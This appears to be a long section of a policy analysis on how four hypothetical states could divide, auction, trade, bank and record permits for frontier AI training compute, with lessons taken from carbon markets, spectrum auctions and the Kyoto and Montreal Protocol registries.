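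A's security argument justifies conditions on how states guard their chips much better than it justifies a low quota. The Diffusion Rule itself let one well-guarded company hold 320,000 advanced chips in a country with a default cap of 50,000. A's strongest argument is that most of the world's training would continue outside the agreement if A refused to sign. That has little to do with fairness, and it justifies giving A a large share at the start but not permanently.

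Climate campaigners proposed separating the two through "contraction and convergence", in which quotas begin near past use and move towards equal amounts per person by a fixed date. If the four states lowered w, the weight on past use, from 1 to 0.5 over ten years, A's quota would fall by 325 permits a year and D's would rise by 275. At the previous section's central estimate of algorithmic progress, A's 6,675 permits after one year would do about as much as 19,000 did at the start, so A could keep training better models as its quota shrank.

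A would lose its lead, and if its government values that lead more than the models, it will not accept any schedule of this kind. D's concern is that most of its permits arrive late and depend on A still being willing to hand them over in year nine.

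## Selling quotas by auction

The four states could sell permits instead of giving them away. Negotiators would not have to agree on how much compute each state deserves, because a state that wanted more could pay for it. They would still have to agree on who gets the money, and that argument would be much like the one over quotas.

Governments already auction pollution rights. The European Union's Emissions Trading System makes power stations and factories hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2025 the Union auctioned 589 million allowances and gave away 492 million, according to ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly review by the Union's securities regulator. Bornstein and Bedi are therefore only partly right to list the system among those that distribute allowances for free.

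### Why sell permits, and to whom

A formula can give permits to a state that has no chips to use them while chips elsewhere stand idle. An auction sends permits to the bidders who will pay the most, usually because they have the most productive use for them. Governments can also tell from the price whether the budget is too large to restrain anybody, in which case permits sell for next to nothing, or whether permits have become so expensive that cheating is tempting. Auctions also raise money. EU auctions of emissions allowances have raised over €230 billion since 2013, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The Commission notes that when regulators give allowances away, companies still charge customers for them and keep the windfall.

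The argument about productive use is weaker for compute than for carbon, because a government might buy permits only to keep them from a rival and then let them expire. That would reduce training, which suits a budget meant for safety, but it would also let a rich state pay to stay ahead. An auctioneer would struggle to tell this motive from real demand, though returning unused permits to the next sale would make the tactic less effective.

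In the EU, member states auction emission allowances to companies. Each state has an auctioneer who sells its share and passes on the proceeds. The states divide 90% of the auctioned allowances according to their emissions in the mid-2000s, and 16 of them, mostly in the east and south, share the other 10% "for the purpose of solidarity". Companies therefore have to bid for allowances, while the auction revenue is largely grandfathered, meaning that states receive it in proportion to their past emissions.

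If companies bid for compute permits, there would be more buyers and a more reliable price, but State A's companies would probably buy most of the permits. States C and D would receive money but no assurance that they could train anything. If governments bid, each could decide what a national model is worth, but the market would have only four buyers. A compromise is to give out most of the budget by formula and auction the rest. The example below does this, with the four governments bidding for 1,000 permits, a tenth of the total.

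### Sealed bids at a single price

The EU's format is a sealed-bid uniform-price auction. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2830* (2023), each bid states a quantity and a price, and bidders can't see each other's bids. The auction platform starts with the highest-priced bid and adds up the quantities until it reaches the amount on sale. Every winner pays the price of the last bid needed to reach that amount, called the clearing price. If the last bidder asked for more than remains, it gets only the remainder. A random draw settles ties, so that bidders who might collude on a price can't be sure of the result.

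Suppose the states bid what the permits are really worth to them:

| State | Permits wanted | Price offered per permit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | $0.9 million |
| B | 400 | $0.7 million |
| C | 300 | $0.4 million |
| D | 200 | $0.3 million |

The prices are invented but plausible. At $30,000 per chip, the 80 H100s needed to use up one permit in a year cost $2.4 million. If the chips last four years, the hardware costs $0.6 million a year, slightly less than a permit at $0.7 million.

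A and B together want exactly 1,000 permits, so B's bid is the lowest accepted and both pay $0.7 million per permit. The sale raises $700 million. A saves $0.2 million on each of its 600 permits, a gain of $120 million. B gains nothing, and C and D get no permits.

If A asks for only 300 permits, C gets the 300 that A gave up, and C's bid sets the price at $0.4 million. A then gains $0.5 million on each permit, or $150 million in total, which is more than it gained with twice as many. Revenue falls from $700 million to $400 million. C values each of its permits at $0.5 million less than A does, so the permits are worth $150 million less to the states as a group. Economists call A's strategy demand reduction, and any buyer large enough to move the price has a reason to consider it.

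More simply, B could lower its bid to $0.41 million. Because B's bid sets the price, it would still beat C and save $116 million. Revenue would fall to $410 million, but the permits would go to the same states as before. If A expected this, it would no longer want to cut its demand, because it could buy all 600 permits at the low price. Revenue therefore depends on what A and B guess about each other.

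A reserve price, below which the auctioneer will not sell, limits the damage. With a reserve of $0.6 million, A's smaller request would leave 300 permits unsold and A's gain could not exceed $90 million, so it would do better to bid honestly. But somebody has to choose the reserve, and compute permits would have no resale market at the start to base it on. European Commission rules use resale prices, requiring the platform to cancel an auction if the price is well below what allowances fetch on the resale market and to spread the unsold amount over the next four sales. The EU faced the same difficulty with its new system for heating and road fuels, and suspended the cancellation rule for at least the first two months of auctions.

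The record of these auctions is good, but it comes from markets with many more buyers. ESMA counts 213 EU auctions in 2025, with an average of 24 bidders and bids for 168% of the allowances on offer. Ten bidders bought almost 90% of the total, but many of the big buyers are banks and traders acting for some of the 10,000 or more installations that need allowances. ESMA found no significant problem with the market's integrity. A sale to four states would also be concentrated, but the bidders would not be acting for a larger group of buyers.

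The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) sells allowances to power stations in ten American states. In June 2026 it received bids from 55 buyers, ranging from $2.69 to $200, and sold 18.3 million allowances at $35 each (RGGI, 2026). RGGI's *Auction 72 Market Monitor Report* (2026) found no material evidence of collusion. However, allowances had been trading at about $45 just before the sale, according to the *RGGI Market Update* (2026) from Xpansiv, which runs a carbon exchange. The gap would be consistent with large buyers holding back, but resale prices dropped to $39.35 when the result came out, so traders may simply have been paying too much. A separate scheme in Massachusetts is closer in size to a four-state market. Potomac Economics (2026), which monitors it, reported ten bidders and a price of $30.00 in March, then eleven bidders and a price of $20.07 in June, for a much larger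 number of allowances. A finance ministry that had budgeted on the March price would have received about a third less per allowance in June.

RGGI also has a safety valve that a compute treaty should probably not copy. When bids above a trigger price exceed the supply, the valve releases extra allowances. In the first auction of 2026, the trigger was $18.22, and RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) records that RGGI sold over 7.8 million extra allowances in addition to the initial 18.2 million. The price still reached $24.99. The price of compute quotas would probably jump when developers believed a much more capable model was within reach, so the valve would allow more training just when governments had most reason to limit it.

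### Paying your own bid, or watching the price rise

In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. The honest bids above would raise $820 million, but no state would make them, because a state that pays the full value of what it wins gains nothing. A and B would each try to guess the lowest bid that would beat C, and offer perhaps $0.41 million. If A guessed too low, it would lose permits to a state that values them less. States that know more about the other bidders do better in this format, and a poor state is less likely to have that knowledge.

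The advantage of an auction in which winners pay what they bid is that everyone understands it. The economist Canice Prendergast helped design an auction for American food banks and argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid. Prendergast (2017) recalls in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that the rest of the group preferred the clarity of paying what you bid. Governments that have to justify a payment to their parliaments may prefer it too.

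In an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer announces a low price, each state says how many permits it wants at that price, and the auctioneer raises the price as long as the total exceeds the supply. At $0.2 million per permit, the four states want 1,500 permits. D drops out above $0.3 million and C above $0.4 million, which leaves A and B wanting exactly the 1,000 permits on sale. The sale ends at just over $0.4 million per permit and raises a little more than $400 million. That is far less than $700 million, but the permits go to the states that value them most. A would also have no reason to ask for less. By requesting only 300 permits, it could end the auction at $0.3 million, but it would gain $180 million instead of $300 million.

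The format's weakness is that rivals can signal to each other through their bids. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of mobile phone spectrum in an ascending auction where each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million, which is 10% more, on the other five. Its rival T-Mobil understood the signal, bid 20 million on the cheaper five and left the others alone. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the spectrum at the same low price. A and B could easily do the same, and no competition authority could prosecute them for it.

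### When 400 permits are worth nothing

So far each permit has been useful by itself, but a training run that needs 500 permits is worth nothing with 400 unless the developer settles for a smaller model. Suppose B wants 500 permits for one such run, which it values at $350 million, still $0.7 million per permit. In the sealed-bid auction, A takes 600 permits and B, as the last bidder, gets the remaining 400, so B pays $280 million and cannot finish its model.

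Bidders who see this risk offer less or stay away. In 1998 the Dutch government sold spectrum in two large lots and sixteen small ones. The large lots sold for more than twice as much per unit, apparently because companies feared winning too few small lots to run a network.

Package bidding removes the risk because B can offer $350 million for 500 permits or nothing. The auctioneer then looks for the combination of bids with the highest total value. If A will accept any number up to 600, the best allocation is 500 each for A and B, worth $800 million. Without B's package, the best allocation would be 600 for A, 300 for C and 100 for D, worth $690 million.

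Unfortunately, no single price produces this result. Below $0.9 million A wants more than 500 permits, and above $0.7 million B wants none. A standard solution, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges each winner for the value that the other bidders lose because of it:

- B pays $690 million − $450 million = $240 million, because the others would get $690 million of value without B and A gets $450 million with it.
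- A pays $530 million − $350 million = $180 million, by the same calculation.

So B pays $0.48 million per permit and A, the richer state, pays $0.36 million. A related rule produced a similar result in Switzerland in 2012, when the phone company Sunrise paid about 482 million francs for its spectrum and Swisscom paid about 360 million francs for a larger amount. An economist can defend these payments, but B's government would have to explain them to its citizens.

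Google tried another approach in its own data centres, which *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes. Engineering teams needed processors, memory and disk in the same place, so they bid for bundles and would get one whole bundle or nothing. Each team listed the bundles that would suit it equally well and the most it would pay, in "budget dollars" issued by the company. Software then ran a clock auction on the teams' behalf. It started from reserve prices that were higher in crowded clusters, then raised the price of every resource in excess demand, moved each team to its cheapest acceptable bundle, and dropped teams once the price passed their limit. The auction stopped when demand no longer exceeded supply.

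With about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, the calculation took a few minutes. Google held six of these auctions over several months. Many teams moved to less crowded clusters, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have meant rewriting their software. Bidders also got better at judging prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.25% to 0.09%, although the share of trades that went through varied between 50% and 88%. Stokely and colleagues were describing their own pilot and had no comparison group. Their results show that a package auction for computing can run smoothly inside one company, but not that it allocates resources better than a good manager would.

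The same clock would work badly for the four states. Once C and D have dropped out, A and B still want 1,100 permits between them. The price rises past $0.7 million, B leaves, A takes 600 and nobody gets the other 400. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not look for the best combination. They chose it partly because a full search becomes too slow with many bidders, which is not a problem with four. States that found the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments unacceptable could instead sell permits in lots of 500 and let smaller users bid for a lot together, which is cruder but would let every winner complete a run.

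### Selling permits the states already hold

In a consignment auction, states receive permits under a formula but must offer them for sale and buy back any they want to use. Each state keeps the proceeds from its own permits. California requires its large private electricity companies to sell their free carbon allowances this way and use the money to benefit their customers. Similarly, EU member states must auction any allowances they don't give to companies.

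Suppose the states consign the 1,000 permits and bid honestly in the sealed-bid format, with B again wanting 400. The price is $0.7 million, A buys 600 and B buys 400, whichever formula they used at the start. The formula only determines who pays whom:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits bought | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Net receipts if shares follow past use | +$70m | −$175m | +$70m | +$35m |
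| Net receipts if shares follow population | −$385m | −$140m | +$105m | +$420m |

The argument over quotas is now about cash, which may make it easier to settle. Negotiators can split a sum of money more finely than a training run, and A can concede some of it without leaving any chips idle. But everyone can see exactly how much A concedes, and a transfer of $385 million a year to other states might be harder to defend at home than an obscure formula for sharing permits.

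Consignment also weakens the incentive for demand reduction. If shares follow past use, A sells 700 permits and buys 600, so a low price hurts it. Asking for only 300 would cost it $180 million. If shares follow population, A can still profit from asking for less, but only by $15 million instead of $30 million. This is an advantage in a market with so few buyers. However, the states would have to require everyone to offer all their permits, because a net seller could otherwise hold some back to raise the price.

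### Charging more for riskier training

The auctions above treat all training compute alike. Joel Christoph proposed a way to distinguish between developers in a World Economic Forum article of February 2026. As Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, sets it out, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, caps the total compute for them, and has developers obtain tradable permits. Independent evaluators assess each developer, and their findings set a multiplier:

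permits required = compute used (in permits of 10^24 FLOP) × multiplier

A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse gets a low multiplier. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the system. Christoph gives no figures, so these are invented. A run that uses 500 permits' worth of compute needs 400 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 750 at a multiplier of 1.5. If each permit costs $0.7 million, the careful developer saves $70 million and the careless one pays an extra $175 million. A company would have a financial reason to invest in security and testing that it might otherwise put off.

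However, a multiplier below one loosens the cap. If every run in the four states earned 0.8, the 10,000 permits would cover 12,500 permits' worth of compute. In the previous section's example, the states used that much before the agreement, so the budget would not cut training at all. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but it would have to predict the average multiplier in advance. It would be easier to give the safest developers a multiplier of one and everyone else a higher one, because total compute could then never exceed the cap, whatever the evaluators decided.

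The multiplier would also put a lot of pressure on the evaluators, because each tenth of a point is worth $35 million on a 500-permit run. If each state licensed its own evaluators, they might be lenient with that state's companies, and the leniency would spread if countries recognised each other's audits, as Christoph suggests. He compares his scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison is uncomfortable because, before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators let large banks calculate many of their own risk weights, and some of these turned out to be much too low.

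Timing is another difficulty, which the article doesn't address. Evaluators can inspect a developer's security and its earlier models before training begins, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A regulator could set a high multiplier at the start and return some of the permits if the finished model passed its tests. By then, though, the developer would have used the compute, and the regulator could only penalize a bad result.

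### Can a poor state win anything?

An auction measures how much a state will pay, which depends on its wealth. D offers $0.3 million per permit mainly because its government is poor, not because its people would benefit less from a model. In the basic example, A and B buy all the permits. D's government could fairly object that this result, though described as efficient, repeats the division by wealth.

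One answer is to limit how much any bidder can buy. The EU's rules allow an auction platform to impose such a limit after consulting the Commission. If no state may take more than 400 of the 1,000 permits, A and B get 400 each and C gets the other 200, at a price of $0.4 million per permit. D still gets nothing, revenue falls to $400 million, and A's gain rises from $120 million to $200 million. In effect, the limit forces A to reduce its demand, which it might have been tempted to do anyway. Bidders can also evade limits by using other names, as A's companies could do by bidding through subsidiaries in C. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers admitted that it had evaded a 35% limit in US Treasury auctions by entering bids in the names of customers who had not authorised them.

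Reserving some of the permits for poorer states is more direct. If only D may bid for 200 of them, D is sure to get them at a price it can afford, but B, which values each one at $0.4 million more, loses them. Since 200 permits cover less than half of a large run, D would also need to save them or pool them with another state. If the organisers lent D money, it might bid more than it could repay. In 1996 the US government reserved a set of mobile phone licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments. The companies bid about $10 billion, the largest winner went bankrupt, and many of the licences lay unused for years while the courts decided who owned them. The organisers should therefore sell reserved permits cheaply or give them away, rather than sell them at high prices on credit.

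Sharing the revenue compensates states that lose the auction without changing the auction itself. If the states divided the $700 million by population, D would get $420 million, the same as under consignment. It could use the money to bid in the next auction or spend it on something it values more than AI. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other shared safety work in countries that have none. This is more modest, and richer states would probably find it easier to accept, since they too benefit if D can check what happens in its data centres. Neither plan gives D a model of its own, and the income would be unreliable. The same 1,000 permits raise $700 million or $400 million depending on what A asks for, while auditors need their salaries every year.

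If bidders use an artificial currency, their wealth doesn't affect how much they can bid. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, used to offer each truckload to whichever food bank had waited longest relative to its need. Under that system, the Idaho food bank was offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them. Since 2005 the food banks have bid for truckloads with "shares", which they can't exchange for money. Prendergast explains that each food bank gets shares in proportion to the poverty in its area. The charity holds sealed-bid auctions twice a day, and every night it redistributes the shares spent that day by the same measure of need. Small food banks can borrow shares and bid jointly for a truckload.

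The food banks wanted very different things. They paid as much for one pound of cereal as for 49 pounds of fresh produce, which most already had plenty of. Those short of food bought larger amounts of the cheap kinds. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Altmann, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, built a separate model of the bidding and found a gain equivalent to 32.7% more food. Most of that gain came from offering many truckloads at once instead of one at a time, so the queue's slowness was a bigger problem than its lack of prices. The auction was still running twice a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

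Unlike food, compute permits are all the same. Suppose each of the four states gets 250 tokens a year, which it can spend only on the 1,000 permits. No state has any reason to keep its tokens, so each spends all 250. A permit then costs one token, and each state gets 250 permits, as it would if the permits were divided equally without an auction. If the states issued tokens by population, the auction would divide the permits by population.

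Tokens become useful when states can save them, or when the things on sale differ. A run of 500 permits costs two years of a state's tokens, so D could save for a year, outbid the others the next, and complete a run that an equal yearly quota would never allow. The states would in effect take turns, with the order depending on how urgently each wanted to go first. In a shared data centre, an earlier month or a faster cluster could also cost more tokens than a later or slower one, much as space in a crowded cluster cost more in Google's market. Google and Feeding America could issue the currency and forbid side deals because they were in charge. No one has that authority over four governments, so A could offer D aid or weapons to bid low.

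Even researchers sharing computers have resisted this kind of market. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005) that people kept proposing markets for computing resources but the idea had not caught on. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues ran auctions on two shared research networks, described in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007), and some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of bidding. The researchers let those users buy immediately at a higher price, and taxed savings to stop others from hoarding currency. Taxing savings would be a mistake for compute permits, because a state like D has to save for a year to have enough for even one run.

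## Recording, trading and saving permits

However the states divide the budget, someone has to keep a ledger of who holds which permits and cancel each permit when a developer uses the compute it covers. If the four states weight past use and population equally, A gets 3,750 permits a year, B 1,750, C 1,250 and D 3,250.

### One permit from issue to retirement

At the start of the year, the ledger keeper creates 10,000 permits and gives each a serial number showing the state, the year and a running number. Permit A-1-3600 goes into A's holding account with the rest of A's quota. A has enough permits for seven runs of 500 permits each, with 250 left over. B has enough for three, also with 250 left over. Either state could complete one more run by buying the other's leftover permits, and B makes the better offer. A sells it permits A-1-3501 to A-1-3750. This brings B's total to 2,000 permits,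 though using them all in one year would take about 160,000 H100s, slightly more than the 150,000 B has. B then retires 500 permits, including A-1-3600, for a run.

In double-entry bookkeeping, every movement appears twice, as a subtraction from one account and an equal addition to another:

| Entry | A's holding account | B's holding account | B's retirement account | C's and D's accounts | Total |
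|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | +3,750 | +1,750 | 0 | +4,500 | +10,000 |
| A sells 250 to B | −250 | +250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B retires 500 | 0 | −500 | +500 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | 3,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

After permits are issued, the changes on each line of the record must add up to zero. If a clerk took 250 permits from A but gave B 2,500, the total would rise from 10,000 to 12,250, making the mistake obvious.

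Permits cannot leave a retirement account once they enter it. UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* lists cancellation separately from retirement, and one kind of cancellation is voluntary. A similar option in a compute ledger would let a government that wanted less AI training buy permits and cancel them.

Members of the Kyoto Protocol retired units after emitting the gases. For compute, it would be safer to make B lock 500 permits before the training run begins, because nobody can undo a finished run.

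At the end of the year, inspectors compare the permits each state has retired with the compute it used. Suppose A used 3,500 permits' worth, B 2,040, C 1,250 and D, which has few chips, only 625. B has retired only 2,000 permits, so it buys 40 more from D and retires those too. The states have now retired 7,415 permits, and D still holds 2,585.

Kyoto also gave its members a long time to make up shortfalls. The second commitment period ended in December 2020, and members had until September 2023 to settle their accounts, according to the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) page *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025). On that timetable, a state that exceeded its compute quota could use the resulting model for more than two years before it had to obtain the missing permits.

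### How Kyoto checked a sale

Under the Kyoto Protocol, 38 governments kept national registries, each with accounts for the government and any companies it allowed to trade. The UN secretariat connected the registries through a central computer system, the International Transaction Log. According to the UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log*, a registry sent the log a proposed transfer, and the log checked it against a fixed list of rules. If the proposal passed, the registries completed the transfer. If it failed, the log returned an error code identifying the failed check, and the registry had to drop the transfer.

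The log checked, among other things, for units that appeared in two registries at once and for units that a state had already retired. If A sold permit A-1-3600 to B and then tried to sell it to C, a similar log would find the permit in B's registry and reject the second sale. The European Union ran a supplementary log for its own, stricter trading rules. Two of the four states could likewise add rules for trades between themselves.

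These checks could not stop a government from selling units it would later need. A state might sell most of its quota, keep the money and go on emitting as before. Kyoto therefore required each seller to keep a "commitment period reserve", equal to the lower of

- 90% of its assigned amount, and
- five times its emissions in the most recently reviewed year.

The log blocked any sale that would take a state's holdings below its reserve. Units the state had already retired counted towards the reserve. The European Union's reserve was about 17.7 billion tonnes, or 90% of its assigned amount.

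For a one-year compute budget, the equivalent would be the lower of 90% of the quota and the previous year's use. If the states used 12,500 permits' worth of compute in the year before the agreement, as in the earlier example, they could sell the following amounts:

| State | Quota | 90% of quota | Last year's use | Reserve | Permits it may sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,750 | 3,375 | 8,750 | 3,375 | 375 |
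| B | 1,750 | 1,575 | 1,875 | 1,575 | 175 |
| C | 1,250 | 1,125 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 125 |
| D | 3,250 | 2,925 | 625 | 625 | 2,625 |

The rule allows A's sale of 250 permits. It works well for D, which can sell the permits it lacks the chips to use. But it relies on last year's figures, so if D sold 2,625 permits and then doubled its training capacity, it would have permits for only half of what it could use. The reserve usefully limits how much a state can earn by overselling, but it does not make the state comply. A could still train at last year's level while holding only 3,375 permits.

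### Counting a sale once

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target, so there is no common stock of units for a log to track. Countries can still sell emission reductions to each other under Article 6. To prevent the seller and the buyer from both counting the same reduction towards their targets, each makes a "corresponding adjustment" to the figures it reports. The seller adds the amount sold to its emissions, and the buyer subtracts it from its own.

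States without a common compute ledger could do the same:

adjusted use = actual use + permits sold − permits bought

State A uses 3,500 permits and sells 250, so it reports 3,750, exactly its quota. State B uses 2,000 and buys 250, so it reports 1,750, also its quota. If A doesn't count the permits it sold, it appears to have 250 left. If it then uses them, the two states will have done 5,750 permits' worth of training under a combined quota of 5,500.

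This method suits countries that won't accept a shared ledger, but it depends on reports that governments write after the sale. Reviewers can point out when the seller's and buyer's figures don't match, but they can't stop the transfer the way Kyoto's log could.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, states only have to report their trades. The treaty text in *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, allows any member to transfer part of its production limit to another if their combined production stays within their combined limits. Both must notify the treaty's secretariat no later than the time of the transfer. The rule was meant to let companies close inefficient factories and concentrate production elsewhere. Early versions limited how much a country could add to its production this way, but the members removed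 that restriction in 1990.

Companies used the rule, though not heavily. *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading* (Mullins 1997), a paper for the OECD, reports that from 1992 to 1995 American companies made 20 international trades, covering 36,000 tonnes of chemicals, and 494 trades with each other, covering 238,000 tonnes. European companies traded between 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it within the European Union.

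By January 1994, however, the secretariat had received no notifications, even though American companies alone had made five international trades. It was not very concerned, because countries were keeping to their national limits. That lack of concern was reasonable for chemicals that only 17 companies produced when the treaty began. It would be much riskier for compute, because a government can't easily confirm from outside that another state is within its limit.

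The United States had its own safeguard. When a company bought production rights abroad, the US Environmental Protection Agency waited for the seller's embassy to declare that its country had reduced its own rights by the same amount. For sales in the other direction, U.S. Code's *Transfers among Parties to Montreal Protocol* (2013) requires the agency to lower the American production limit at the time of the transfer. These rules served the same purpose as a corresponding adjustment two decades before the Paris Agreement, and they required the seller's country to make the reduction before the buyer could use the rights.

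Sales to developing countries raised a separate problem because these countries had no production limits until 1999, which left no combined limit to check a sale against. The secretariat concluded in UNEP's *Transfer of Production Rights under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993) that developing countries could probably not receive production rights before then. A compute ledger should have the same restriction, because if A sold permits to a state outside the agreement, nobody could check whether that state used only what it had bought.

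### The case for saving

D ended the year with 2,585 unused permits. If it can save them for later years, which emissions regulators call banking, it will not lose quota when a data centre is delayed. Saving also steadies the price. If buyers expect permits to cost $0.7 million next year and want a 10% return, they will pay up to $0.64 million for a spare permit today. If permits expire in December, a spare one is worth nothing by the end of the month.

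In the trial phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, regulators issued too many allowances and most companies could not carry them into the next phase, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. American power companies, by contrast, could save their sulphur dioxide allowances, which gave them a reason to cut pollution before they had to. Mullins reports that the owners of about 180 boilers joined that scheme early to earn allowances.

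A state has a further reason to save compute permits because compute, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, becomes more useful as algorithms improve. At the first section's central estimate of algorithmic progress, a permit achieves 2.8 times as much if used after one year and eight times as much after two. States might therefore save permits even when they have useful runs to carry out.

### Three years of quota at once

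If A saves its whole quota for two years, it will have 11,250 permits once it receives its third-year quota, more than the four states' entire budget for one year. It could use all of them in one training run of more than 10^28 FLOP, over twenty times the largest that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025. The run would take about 15 months on A's 700,000 H100s. Two years of better algorithms would let it achieve as much as a run using 90,000 permits would have at the start.

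The states would still have kept to their budget, because they used no more than the 30,000 permits they issued over the three years. In climate policy this would matter little, since the damage from carbon dioxide depends mostly on the total that has built up. With AI, the size of a single run may matter more.

The states could make permits expire, reduce the value of saved ones, limit how many a state may hold, or set a threshold for each run. The table shows how many permits A could use for training in the third year's effort under each rule:

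| Rule | Permits A could use in one effort | Largest single run |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited saving | 11,250 | 11,250 |
| Permits expire after a year | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Saved permits lose 65% of their value each year | 5,545 | 5,545 |
| No state may save more than 500 | 4,250 | 4,250 |
| Threshold of 500 permits per run | 11,250 | 500 |
| Saving limit and threshold together | 4,250 | 500 |

Letting unused permits expire at the end of each year is the simplest rule, but it wastes permits and encourages states to carry out pointless runs in December. It also hurts small states most, because a state that receives 250 permits a year could never complete a run that needs 500 on its own.

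Expiring permits also leave a loophole. Members of the Montreal Protocol could not save unused production rights, but they could stockpile chemicals made within their limits. Nobody can stockpile compute, but A can store a partly trained model. It could use 3,750 permits on the same model every year for three years and reach 11,250 without saving any. A rule on saved permits cannot prevent this; only a threshold that counts all the compute used on a model, in whatever year, can.

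The discount of 65% in the table roughly cancels out algorithmic progress, so that a saved permit does no more than it would have done in the year of issue. It is very hard on small states. One that receives 250 permits a year and saves them all would approach a maximum of about 387:

250 ÷ (1 − 0.354) ≈ 387

It could never reach 500. A 20% annual discount would let it do so in its third year, but would also let A accumulate 9,150.

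A ceiling on holdings has to be at least as high as A's yearly quota, or A would lose permits as soon as it received them. So the ceiling cannot stop A from using 3,750 permits at once. A could also evade it by selling spare permits to a friendly state and buying them back later. To prevent this, the ceiling would have to apply to every account, including company accounts, and the ledger keeper would have to count permits that a state had agreed to buy toward its holdings.

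A threshold per run deals with the danger most directly, but it takes the most work to enforce, because inspectors have to decide which chips worked on which model and whether two models should count as one. A could also use 11,250 permits for 22 simultaneous runs of the maximum size, with some models producing training data for others. That might be less dangerous than one enormous run, but it would still suddenly increase what A could do.

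The best combination is probably a threshold and a small saving allowance, such as 500 permits per state. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no draft treaty includes such a term. A small state could save up for a large run, while A could add only 13% to its quota for the third year. D would reasonably object, because it would lose most of its unused permits unless it sold them in time.

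### Borrowing from next year

Borrowing lets a state use future years' permits now. If A could borrow two years' quota, it could start the 11,250-permit run in the first year and finish it early in the second. It would then have no permits until the fourth year and would have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

A state that means to repay would give up more than it borrowed. Each permit that A gives up a year later could have done 2.8 times as much as the one it borrowed, and the other states might also charge interest. At 20% a year, a debt of 1,000 permits would grow to 1,440 in two years. But interest would not deter a state that expects to leave before repaying, so the states most eager to borrow would be the ones least likely to repay.

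A rule against borrowing also needs careful timing. For years, EU companies received each year's free allowances about two months before they had to hand in allowances for the previous year's emissions, so they could use the new ones to cover those emissions. The four states could prevent this by checking the year in each permit's serial number. A small overdraft, perhaps 2% of a state's quota, would cover measurement errors without allowing a large extra run.

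### The thefts of 2011

Allowances in the EU's carbon market also had serial numbers, and officials recorded each transfer in both national registries and a central log, but thieves still stole some. *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011), a briefing by the French climate research institute I4CE, reports that thieves attacked the registries of five countries in January 2011. The Czech theft happened after a bomb scare had emptied the registry operator's building.

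The European Commission's *Emissions Trading* (2011) estimates the loss at roughly 2 million allowances, while the law firm HFW's *Victim of stolen carbon credits* puts it at 3.1 million, worth about €45 million. HFW's figure includes 1 million from the cement maker Holcim's Romanian account, but CBS News reports that allowances had already disappeared from that account the previous November. HFW may have counted some of that earlier theft, which would explain most of the difference, since its total without Holcim is 2.1 million.

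On 19 January the Commission suspended transfers in every national registry, although the stolen allowances were less than 0.02% of those in circulation. Companies could still hand in allowances for their emissions. Registries reopened only after they met minimum security standards.

The central log was little help because the thieves were moving real allowances out of real accounts. A log can check that an account holds permit A-1-3600, but not whether the person using the password is entitled to sell it. Germany had lost 250,000 allowances to phishing a year earlier. It had since begun sending a code to the user's mobile phone for each sensitive transaction, according to *German emissions trading registry safe for all*, a statement by the German environment agency (UBA). Some other countries had weaker protection, and thieves could sell allowances stolen there to buyers anywhere in the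 system.

The EU then replaced the national registries with a single one. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers On Emissions Trading* (2011) sets out the new rules. A second person had to approve each transaction, and most transfers took 26 hours so that a seller could cancel a fraudulent one. The Commission also hid serial numbers from traders, because lists of stolen allowances had circulated after the thefts and buyers feared having to return any they had bought. An honest buyer could now keep stolen allowances. The European Court of Auditors (2015) noted far fewer reported incidents but still wanted stricter checks on people opening accounts.

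A compute ledger could be slower and more open than this. Four governments might make only a few dozen transfers a year, so each transfer could take a week and require both sides to confirm it through a separate channel. The governments would have little reason to hide permit serial numbers from each other. The delay matters most before a government retires a permit, because returning a stolen permit does not undo the training it covered.

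### Whom the states must trust

| Type of ledger | Whom the states must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One central ledger | The organisation that runs it, and its contractors | One break-in or corrupt official can affect every account |
| National ledgers with a shared log | Each government to guard its own accounts, and the log's operator to check transfers | Thieves can enter through the least secure ledger |
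| Cryptographic ledger | The authors of the software, the people who hold the keys, and most of the states | A stolen key can produce a valid transfer |

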